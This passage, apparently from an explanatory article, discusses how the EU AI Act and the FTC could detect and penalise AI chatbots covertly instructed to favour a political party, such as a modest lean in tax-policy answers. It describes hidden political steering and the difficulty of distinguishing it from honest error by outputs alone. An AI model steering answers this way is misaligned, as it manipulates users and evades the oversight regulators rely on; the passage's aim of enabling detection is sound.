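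The EU's AI Act requires providers to document what a model is designed to optimise, a duty most naturally read as covering an instruction to favour a political party. A provider that leaves the instruction out could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Users might still never learn of the instruction, because the authorities must keep the documentation confidential. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but a modest lean in answers about tax policy is unlikely to fall under that ban.

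All of this assumes that someone finds the briefing. PYMNTS reports that the FTC has no test for telling an honest error from deliberate steering, and a model's answers alone aren't enough to tell them apart. The agency can order companies to hand over information, as it did in September 2025 when it questioned seven chatbot companies about child safety. Sayyed suggests using this power again to find out whether the steering that worries the FTC happens. An order for guidelines, gold labels and records of dismissed annotators would come much closer to answering that than an order for system prompts alone.
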